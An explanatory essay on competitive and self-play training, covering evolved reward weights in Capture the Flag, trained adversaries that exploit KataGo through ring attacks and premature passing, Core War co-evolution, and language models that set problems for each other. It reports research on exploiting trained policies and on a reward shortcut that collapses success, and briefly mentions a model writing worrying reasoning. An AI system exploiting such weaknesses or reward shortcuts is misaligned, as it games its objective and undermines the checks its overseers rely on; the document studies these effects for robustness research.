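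In Capture the Flag, the reward weights take the place of h₀ and h₁, and winning takes the place of the true score. The process works as follows:

1. The trainer picks an agent at random and draws three more to join it, favouring agents of similar strength. If the first agent beats a candidate with probability x, the candidate's chance of selection is proportional to exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2σ²), with σ = 1/6. An evenly matched candidate is about seven times as likely to join as one that the first agent beats 83% of the time. The trainer then splits the four into teams at random.
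2. Each agent learns by gradient from its own rewards in the game.
3. From time to time, the trainer compares an agent with another one from the population. It uses their Elo ratings to estimate how a team of two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's network, reward weights and hyperparameters.
4. Each copied reward weight or hyperparameter has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down.
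5. The altered agent plays 1,000 games before its weights can change again.

The preprint gives the threshold for copying as a win probability below 70%. Taken literally, this rule would sometimes make agents copy weaker ones, so the stronger agent presumably needed at least a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points. Each agent played around 450,000 games, which would take a person more than four years without a break.

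### How the rewards changed

Jaderberg and colleagues show how three of the 13 reward weights changed relative to the others. Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opposing team capturing a flag both doubled.

The agents' behaviour changed at the same time. They learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they often followed their teammates, but later they mostly stopped. They defended their home base more towards the end, as the penalty for opponents' captures grew. The growing penalty may have made them defend more, but better attackers would also have given them more reason to defend.

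### What evolved rewards contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues trained several simpler versions to see which parts of the design mattered. The table shows how they did in a cooperative test, in which two copies of an agent collect flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents. The game's scripted bots averaged 14 flags in this test.

| Training partners | Rewards | Network | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|
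| copies of itself | Quake's points | standard | 9 |
| population | Quake's points | standard | 14 |
| population | evolved | standard | 23 |
| population | evolved | with fast and slow memory | 37 |

Only the rewards differ between the second and third rows. Evolved rewards raised the score by nine flags, compared with five for training in a population and 14 for the better network. But Quake's points reward only six of the 13 events and penalize none, while the evolved rewards covered all 13 from the start. No version used fixed weights for all 13 events, so some of the gain may come from the longer list of events rather than evolution.

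Forty people with experience of first-person games also played with and against the full agents, in randomly mixed teams and without knowing which players were agents. Synced (2019) reports ratings of 1,600 for the agents, 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. The study's rating formula implies that two agents would beat two strong humans about 97% of the time. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's account of the *Science* version, reports that participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than the humans.

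Quick reactions gave the agents an advantage. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, while humans took 559. DeepMind therefore trained another set of agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players still won only 21% of their games against them.

Two professional game testers also looked for weaknesses in the original agents. On one fixed map, they could win consistently after six hours by working out the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, they won only 25% of games after 12 hours of practice.

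### How much did competition decide?

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature does not define a reward function for animals, so evolution must have given them some kind of preferences. Something similar happened on a small scale in Capture the Flag. The designers chose winning as the outer objective but didn't decide how much an agent should gain from a tag or lose from an opponent's capture. Agents inherited these weights with occasional mutations, and the weights spread if their agents won.

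The reward weights that helped an agent win also depended on the other agents. For instance, a penalty for opponents' captures probably helps little when opponents rarely capture a flag. Unlike the pools in PSRO and AlphaStar's final league, the population had no frozen copies, so all 30 agents kept adapting to one another.

But the designers wrote the list of events, so an agent could not evolve a reward for anything else, such as exploring the map. They also chose which events started with a positive reward and which with a negative one. Mutation only multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, so it could change the size of a reward or penalty but never turn one into the other.

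Evolution was also limited to few rounds. Changes were at least 1,000 games apart, so a lineage could go through at most 450 rounds of copying and mutation. If each weight mutated independently, about half of all copies inherited all 13 reward weights unchanged, and a weight needed four upward mutations to double. Over the same period, each agent's network went through roughly 600,000 gradient updates. Nearly all of the agents' skill must have come from these updates, since evolution changed at most a few dozen numbers and otherwise only selected which networks to keep.

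Another problem is that an agent copies the winner's network, reward weights and hyperparameters all at once. A useless weight can spread because it belongs to an agent with a good network, much as a neutral gene can spread alongside a useful one. This makes it hard to tell from a single run whether a trend in the weights reflects selection. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) ran their own population-based training three times with different random seeds. One of the learning rates fell in all three runs, but other hyperparameters developed less consistently, which suggests that they affected performance less.

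Population-based training is also greedy, as Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced it. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) illustrates this with learning rates. Good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the training, but population-based training tends to lower it too soon and produces a worse network. Similarly, a set of reward weights that helps only after long practice could be eliminated before its benefits appear.

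Finally, the evolved weights describe what training reinforced. They don't directly show what goals, if any, the finished network represents.

### Later work on evolved rewards

Liu and colleagues applied the method to simulated two-against-two soccer, with 32 agents and rewards for scoring, not conceding, moving towards the ball and moving the ball towards the goal. An agent became eligible for replacement if its expected win rate against another agent fell below 47%, a much smaller gap than in Capture the Flag. It then copied the other agent's whole network but, on average, only half of its hyperparameters, chosen at random. Each reward also had its own evolving discount, so an agent could chase the ball for immediate reward while planning further ahead to score.

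The reward for running towards the ball soon lost importance, and the agents chased the ball less. The penalty for conceding a goal fell almost to zero at first but rose again towards the end. Capture the Flag had shown a similar shift from attack to defence. Long passes also became far more common, although none of the rewards was for passing.

A larger set of rewards is harder to evolve. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, a 2021 study of humanoid players, added rewards meant to encourage coordination. Players trained with them moved the ball towards the goal about 30% more slowly than those with the standard rewards. The additional weights seemed hard to optimize by evolution, perhaps because the population had only 16 members.

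Whether evolved rewards are selfish can depend on whose success the trainer selects for. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used a game in which five agents collect apples. The apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean up waste, which earns no reward. Each agent had a small reward network that could add a reward or penalty based on how well all five agents had recently done.

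When each agent had its own reward network, met others at random and evolved according to its individual score, the networks didn't help, and the group ended up with almost no apples. The agents did much better when all five in a game shared a reward network that evolution selected by the group's total score. Individual reward networks also worked well if cooperative agents mostly played with one another. In Capture the Flag, teammates win or lose together, so selection for winning did not create a conflict between an agent's interests and its team's.

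*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) rewards agents directly for the survival of their own genotype and, to a lesser degree, of similar ones. This approach writes an evolutionary criterion into the reward instead of letting drives evolve to serve it. *PopuLoRA* (2026) keeps the replacement step and applies it to adapters, which are small add-ons to a language model.

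In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) let language models write whole reward functions as programs, so the list of possible rewards is no longer fixed. Each reward has its own agent, which is trained on it. The agents don't play against one another, but each is also tested on every other agent's reward. A reward survives only if its own agent scores higher on it than any other agent in the population and beats random play. One language model uses the results to plan new rewards, and another writes them.

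In one run on a card game, one agent was so versatile that it beat several specialists on the specialists' own rewards. Those rewards died out, and variety recovered only after the language models wrote new ones. A reward's survival therefore depended on which other agents were present, even though there was no contest to win. Across four simulated environments, the final populations were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planner.

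A planner that deliberately maintains variety makes the process more like breeding than natural selection, which has no planner. But the designers give up some control, because they no longer specify what the agents should achieve. Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside controlled simulations, automatically generated objectives could lead to unintended goals.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, shows how selected rewards can fail in new conditions. Metoyer searched for rewards that helped single agents solve puzzles with keys and doors. The rewards worked like needs that built up over time and were relieved by events such as picking up an object. The best reward from one search also helped on a puzzle that the search hadn't used. But when Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs without any effort, the average success rate during training on one of the original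 puzzles fell from 83% to 14%. The search had never penalized rewards open to this shortcut, because the shortcut didn't exist at the time. Competition between agents would also fail to penalize such rewards unless some agents found the shortcut during training and lost games because of it.

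## Go: weaknesses that self-play leaves and attempts to repair them

A weakness can survive training if no opponent in the pool exploits it. The Go program KataGo is a well-studied example. It comes from a single lineage trained by self-play, with no exploiters, and has long been stronger than the best human players. But researchers have repeatedly trained opponents that beat it despite being bad at Go overall.

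In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each player is to win. A search then tries promising moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. The amount of search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position. KataGo plays against itself using this search, and the network learns to predict which moves the search chooses and who wins. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the name refers to kata, martial arts sequences practised without an opponent.

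### Training an attacker

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a version of KataGo and trained a second network to beat it. This attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reached KataGo's turn, the attacker predicted the reply by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to that network's parameters.

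The attacker started with random parameters, so it would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo, moved on to later versions as its win rate rose, and then gradually increased KataGo's search. The trained attacker approximates a best response to one fixed policy, much like an AlphaStar exploiter whose target never changes.

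The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The table shows the second attacker's results, using 600 visits per move, against KataGo without the rule.

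| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo against the attack, but it isn't a practical defence because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate lowered this to 10%.

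The attacker leads KataGo to surround one of the attacker's groups with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Wu thinks the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that form a ring, which are very rare in its training games. Self-play probably does little to correct this because both sides use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side has a reason to attack it, so a side that builds a ring seldom loses because of it.

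Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. This non-transitivity occurs at a superhuman level of play, although other researchers had argued that cycles in games like Go shrink as skill rises. The attacker loses to amateurs because its training rewarded only wins against KataGo, so it never had to learn sound Go. Its plan fails against anyone who captures the group inside the ring in time.

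No program plays Go perfectly, so some weakness was bound to exist, but it is surprising that such a simple one went unnoticed for about three years while professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo to practise and to analyse games. A Go expert on the research team learned to exploit it by studying the attacker's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

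### Three kinds of repair

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a new version with just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, using a variation of the same strategy.

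In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest with later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. They trained new attackers against the repaired system in each case.

One attacker used a new kind of ring against the December 2023 version of KataGo. Another exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, even though a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training games. By May 2024, the first attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the second's from 91% to zero. A third attacker, which tended to use larger rings, then won most of its games against the May 2024 version.

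Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and retraining, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender.

The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that such networks might learn a local way of evaluating groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch on its own self-play games until it played about as well as the top human players.

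The table shows how new attackers did. Each attacker's cost includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Repaired system | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | new ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
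| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Defender after nine rounds | ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attacker trained against the transformer took more compute to train than its victim, mainly because the transformer had trained only briefly. The original attacker, which had not trained against a transformer, also won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. The transformer's weakness to ring attacks appeared early in training and grew as its play improved. A convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison followed the same pattern. They conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect self-play, though they can't rule out a more general problem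 with neural networks.

None of the repaired systems was as robust as human players. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring.

### Progress without security

The nine rounds can be tested as biologists tested water fleas and their parasites, by matching each side against opponents from other times. With at least 16 visits, the final defender won most games against every attacker from the first eight rounds. Attackers that could beat their own round's defender could also beat the earlier ones, so the contest looks more like an arms race than rock-paper-scissors.

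The defenders probably kept their gains because their training data still included games from all earlier rounds. Old games dropped out of the attackers' training data, so the attackers' newer strategies must have also worked against older defenders.

Retraining also made KataGo harder to beat. The original attacker won 82% of games against the unrepaired version at a million visits, while the ninth-round attacker won 42% against the final defender at 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The repairs slightly weakened ordinary play, and the final defender lost 66% of its games to the 2022 version it had started from.

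Learning to stop one ring attack did not teach the defenders to stop ring attacks in general. All nine attackers used rings that differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but each variation was partly a new problem for the networks. They therefore kept their gains against known attacks but could still lose to a new one.

Win rates also depend on how well the attacker trained, so a low win rate doesn't show that a defender is secure. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, but the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat every defender from all nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers got stuck on poor versions of the strategy.

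### The position in 2026

Since these tests, the KataGo project has released its first official transformer networks, in July 2026, and begun using them for self-play, in late August, according to its training site. They are stronger than the earlier networks for the same amount of computation. The site's ratings are based on games between various KataGo networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but this does not replace training an attacker, because all the networks could share a weakness.

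The evidence on transformers is mixed. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this reduced the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But the ring attack already existed, and the Go experiments have repeatedly shown that resisting an old attack is weak evidence of resisting a new one. KataGo's site gives no results against trained attackers for the 2026 networks, so it is unclear how much harder they are to exploit.

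In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the hand-made examples. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because fights between groups can differ in so many ways that some unusual combination, with a large enough ring, will still cause a mistake.

KataGo is clearly strong on average. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap (信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). The deciding game was a fairly calm contest over territory. By contrast, the expert who used the ring attack on an older version could give KataGo nine stones and still win. Ratings and exhibition matches measure strength in ordinary play and can completely miss this kind of weakness.

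### Would a league have closed the gap?

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest that PSRO or a league like AlphaStar's might produce more robust Go programs, but neither team tried it. The strongest evidence for this is that KataGo quickly learned to resist any particular attack. The defenders in the nine rounds needed only 282 GPU-days of training in total, where a GPU-day is one day's work by a V100 graphics processor. An exploiter in the training pool would have found the ring attack, and KataGo would have learned to stop at least that version of it.

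The nine rounds were already a small league, with one main agent and one exploiter, and they did not make the main agent secure. A larger league would differ in ways that might matter. For example, AlphaStar regularly reset its exploiters, whereas each of the nine attackers continued from the one before, which may have kept their strategies similar. But resets might not have helped much. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers from an early network that had not yet learned the ring attack. One found the two-stone gift, but the other, trained against the final defender, still learned a ring attack.

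Timing might matter too. The nine rounds began after KataGo had trained for years by self-play. Since the weakness appears early in training, exploiters present from the start might have stopped the network from settling on a faulty way of judging groups. The Go experiments described here did not test this.

The computing power needed to find attacks is another obstacle. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as the defenders. At that rate, about 570 GPU-days per attack, the computing power used for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024 would produce about 73 attacks. That might be enough if the network began to generalise from them, but not if every variation needed its own example. Tseng and colleagues therefore call for ways to find varied attacks with less computing power, and for defences that generalise better.

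AlphaStar doesn't settle the question, because DeepMind did not directly measure how exploitable its final agents were. AlphaStar's main exploiters succeeded less often as training went on, but this is weak evidence of security, because the attackers in Go also faltered for several rounds before a longer run succeeded. StarCraft II also differs from Go in having hidden information, and AlphaStar relied heavily on human games.

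A fair test would train two Go programs with the same total computing power, one by self-play alone and one with exploiters from the start. Researchers would then freeze both programs and give new attackers equal budgets to beat each one. The attackers would have to be new because the second program would already have trained against the league's exploiters.

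## Core War: programs evolved against all their predecessors

PSRO took some of its ideas from competitive co-evolution, which improves programs by mutation and selection instead of gradients. Digital Red Queen, a 2026 experiment, combines this older approach with a language model and shows unusually clearly what happens when each new competitor has to face all the earlier ones.

### Parasites for sorting networks

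In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks. A sorting network sorts a list through a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The smallest network then known for 16 items had 60 steps.

Hillis spread 65,536 sorting networks over a grid, scored them on how many test lists they sorted correctly, and let the better half reproduce. The best network had 65 steps. Populations tended to settle on a few imperfect designs, and most tests soon became too easy to show which networks were better.

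Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When an imperfect design became common, tests that exposed its flaws spread, which gave rarer designs an advantage. This frequency-dependent selection kept the populations from getting stuck even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network now had 61 steps, though Hillis had started all the networks with 32 steps that most of the best known designs share.

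### Measuring progress when the opponent changes too

Hillis could be sure that the networks had improved because a sorting network can be tested completely. If it correctly sorts all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones, it will sort any 16 items. Most contests have no such test. If a robot predator catches its prey faster than it did 100 generations ago, the predator may have improved or the prey may have got worse. If both improve at the same rate, their scores may not change.

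In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed saving the best individual of each generation and later matching individuals against their opponents' ancestors, much as biologists did with water fleas and revived parasites. Later researchers distinguished local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress against past opponents and global progress against all possible opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays the move that beats its latest version makes local progress every round but no lasting historical or global progress. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), competitive co-evolution experiments had most often led to a cycle in which similar strategies were repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered.

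Rosin and Belew proposed the hall of fame as a remedy in 1997. The trainer stores the champion of every generation and draws opponents at random from all of them, so past champions get equal weight, as past moves do in fictitious play.

The hall of fame encourages historical progress, but not necessarily global progress. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon describe an experiment from Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*. Robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors' opponents than robots evolved without one, but in some settings they lost when the two groups met. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon explain that old champions make up a growing share of the opponents, so selection increasingly favours whatever works against that run's past champions.

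Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared the hall of fame with three other methods on simulated predator and prey robots. They ran each method ten times with the same amount of simulation, then tested the champions of all 40 runs against one another. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
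| Hall of fame | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Hall of fame that discards weak opponents once it is full | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Hall of fame shared by ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| No archive, with a check against opponents not used in training | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods made global progress in the long run, but the three with archives sometimes got worse temporarily. Sharing the archive among ten populations helped, presumably because the opponents were more varied. The method in the last row keeps 80 robots of each kind and trains copies of some against ten selected opponents. A trained copy replaces a weaker robot only if it does better against all 80 opponents. This test discards changes that help only against the training opponents, which a hall of fame does not do directly.

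### How Digital Red Queen works

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of accumulating champions to Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, that fight inside a simulated computer. Its memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the computer executes instructions from each warrior in turn. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including those holding an opponent's code.

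A warrior can split into many processes that run in parallel, and it stays alive as long as at least one of them is running. A process ends when it executes a DAT instruction, so some warriors scatter DATs through memory where an opponent might execute them. Others copy themselves to many places or search for the opponent before attacking.

Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t, it looks for a new warrior that does as well as possible in a battle with all the earlier champions:

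wₜ = argmax_w E[Fitness(w; {w₀, …, wₜ₋₁})]

The expectation E is an average over random starting positions. The new warrior fights all its predecessors at once, with no solver to weight them by importance, whereas fictitious play and PSRO choose opponents from a mixture of past policies.

In a battle among N warriors that lasts T steps, the fitness of warrior i is

Fitness(wᵢ) = Σₛ (N/T) × aᵢ(s) / Σⱼ aⱼ(s)

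where aᵢ(s) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step s and 0 if it is not. At every step, the warriors that are still alive share N/T points equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. In a battle against ten predecessors, a warrior that survives alongside all of them also scores 1, but it scores 6 if all ten crash at the halfway point.

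The formula therefore rewards both staying alive and eliminating others. It doesn't depend on who caused a crash, so a warrior that survives while its opponents destroy one another scores as much as one that destroys them itself.

### The search within a round

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposes the changes. Its prompt contains a short manual for Redcode, the language of Core War, and an instruction to modify a given warrior in ways that could improve it. The model doesn't receive the results of the warrior's battles. In preliminary tests, Kumar and colleagues found no significant gain from larger models.

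A search that kept only the best warrior so far could easily get stuck, because a small change to a program often breaks it and a good design may require several steps that don't help at first. Kumar and colleagues therefore used MAP-Elites, a method that preserves variety. It sorts warriors into a grid according to how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. Each cell of the grid holds one warrior, and the search repeats four steps:

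1. Pick a random warrior from the grid.
2. Have the language model modify it.
3. Run the new warrior in battles to measure its fitness and find its cell.
4. Keep the new warrior if the cell is empty or if it is fitter than the one already there.

A warrior that starts a few processes therefore never competes for its place with one that starts thousands, so a mediocre warrior can survive long enough to become the ancestor of a good one. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in a single cell, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

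On average across many grids, the fittest warriors started many processes and used little memory. An opponent can eliminate such a warrior only by stopping all of its processes. Among warriors with few processes, those that used more memory did better.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. The table compares warriors produced by the language model alone with the evolved ones.

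| Warriors | Share of the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One warrior written by the model, on average | beats 1.7% |
| Eight warriors written by the model, taken together | beat 22.1% |
| All the evolved specialists, taken together | beat 89.1%, beat or tie 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist, on average | beats or ties 27.9% |

A separate specialist was evolved to beat each human warrior, so the 96.3% means that the search can nearly always find an answer to a known opponent. But these specialists did poorly against other opponents. Optimizing against a fixed opponent rewards anything that exploits its particular weaknesses, as the attackers trained against KataGo also showed.

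The main experiment consisted of 96 runs. Each run had many rounds and started from a different human warrior. Kumar and colleagues varied the history length K, the number of past champions a new warrior had to face. With K = 1 it faced only the latest champion, and with K = 10 it faced the last ten. They measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human warriors it beat or tied in one-on-one battles.

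Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length. This is better evidence of global progress than victories over earlier champions, because the human warriors came from outside the run and did not change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of one of the more successful champions, which beat 80% of the human warriors and tied with another 4%.

Generality rose even with K = 1, although replying only to the latest opponent in rock-paper-scissors just cycles through the same three moves. One likely reason is that Core War also has a transitive part, so some improvements help against almost every opponent. Another likely reason is that every round began with all the earlier champions in the grid as possible parents, so their code could be reused even when they no longer served as opponents.

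A longer history reduced cycling. Across all the runs, Kumar and colleagues counted 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors trios among the champions with K = 10 than with K = 1.

Generality is an average, so a warrior with a high score can still have a serious weakness. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) propose measuring robustness separately, as a player's worst result against any opponent. They evolved players of the video game Pong with four versions of a co-evolution method and held a tournament among them. In a typical run, the best player beat between 54% and 64% of its opponents, depending on the version and the side of the table. Yet robustness was zero for all four versions, meaning that every player failed to score a single point against at least one opponent. Kumar and colleagues report no comparable worst-case figure for their warriors,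 so it is unclear how well the most general ones would do against a new attacker evolved to beat them.

### Similar behaviour from different code

The 96 runs started from different warriors, but their champions behaved more alike as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues measured each champion's behaviour by its list of scores against the human warriors, and the variance of these lists across runs fell. They also used a model that turns text into a list of numbers to compare the champions' code, and the variance of the code across runs stayed about the same. They liken this to convergent evolution in nature, where insects and mammals evolved eyes independently.

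The measure of code was crude, but a simple linear model using the same kind of numbers predicted a warrior's generality fairly well, explaining up to 46% of its variance. The flat variance in code therefore probably reflects real differences between the programs.

Some of the convergence in behaviour would follow from rising generality alone, even if the warriors didn't share a strategy, because warriors that win more can differ in fewer of their results. Two warriors that each beat half of the human warriors can have opposite results against every one of them. If each beats 80%, their results can differ against at most 40%.

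The convergence is also weak. It doesn't appear in every run, and Kumar and colleagues detected it only by combining many runs. The trend they fitted is logarithmic, so full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. They suggest that the runs tend towards a single general-purpose behaviour, but the data show only a slow drift in that direction.

### How much of the Red Queen remains?

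Kumar and colleagues named their method after the Red Queen hypothesis because each new warrior faces a changed set of opponents, but the set changes less each round as champions accumulate. In round 2 the newest champion is one of two opponents, and in round 10 it is one of ten. Kumar and colleagues point out that the objective changes more slowly as a result, and that this partly explains why behaviour within each run also settled down. Miconi and Channon describe the same effect in the hall of fame. Limiting the history to the last K champions would keep the newest one's share from falling below 1/K, but later warriors might lose the ability to beat older strategies.

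A long history thus suppresses fluctuating selection, in which old types become successful again, even though this is part of the dynamic the method is named after. The result is closer to an arms race that gradually slows. Of the settings Kumar and colleagues tested, K = 1 keeps the objective changing the most, and it also produced far more cycles than K = 10.

Old champions also never adapt, since a defeated champion returns in the next round with the same code. Unlike the species in Van Valen's original hypothesis, champions that fail to keep up do not die out. They remain opponents for as long as the history includes them.

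Digital Red Queen has differential copying and inherited variation within each round, as warriors in the grid leave modified copies and can lose their places to fitter ones. But these warriors don't fight one another, and their opponents change only between rounds, when the search adds one champion to a single line of winners. Each warrior's expected fitness is therefore fixed for the round. Hillis's networks and parasites were closer to natural selection in this respect, because two whole populations reproduced and adapted to each other at the same time.

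Kumar and colleagues describe their method as deliberately minimal and suggest letting many warriors evolve together in a shared environment. The warriors could then respond to one another, but they might have to rediscover strategies that had died out, a problem the hall of fame was meant to solve.

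## Language models: teachers and students trained against each other

In Digital Red Queen, the language model that wrote the warriors never changed. Other researchers have trained the language models themselves through competition, usually by having one model set problems for another.

Language models learn much of their skill in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program grades the attempts, and a training step makes the successful ones more likely. A model learns nothing this way from problems it always or never solves, so it needs a steady supply of problems it solves only some of the time. In most systems, people still have to choose the problems.

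A model that learns to write problems might provide this supply, much as self-play provides a well-matched opponent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes frameworks that use a single model, two agents in different roles, or larger groups of interacting agents.

### One model in two roles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to both propose and solve programming problems. Each problem is built from a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. Python runs the programs and checks the answers, so grading doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

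The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1
- 1 − r̄ otherwise

The proposer earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, and 0.125 if it succeeds seven times. Both roles also lose points for badly formatted responses.

Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most for the hardest problem that the solver manages at least once. In practice, very hard problems often go unsolved and earn nothing. If the solver succeeds with probability p on each of n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

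(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65, when p is about 26%. A problem with a 5% chance of success earns 0.29, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.10.

The resulting models scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier ones trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Training on code also raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models, by 10.9 and 15.2 points. However, a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying chains of reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues call for more work on safety in such training.

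The "zero" in the title refers only to data for this stage of training, since the models had already learned from a great deal of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) starts instead with two untrained networks. One writes programs that generate byte sequences, and the other learns to predict them. The first earns rewards for sequences at the limit of what the second can predict. With more computing power, the second network got steadily better at predicting natural data, which neither network had seen. Levine calls this an initial proof of concept.

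Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore score answers with a separate network called a reward model. One language model acts as both challenger and solver. The solver earns R(q, a), the score for its answer a to instruction q. The challenger earns −V(q), where V(q) is the solver's average score over several answers to q, so the game is zero-sum.

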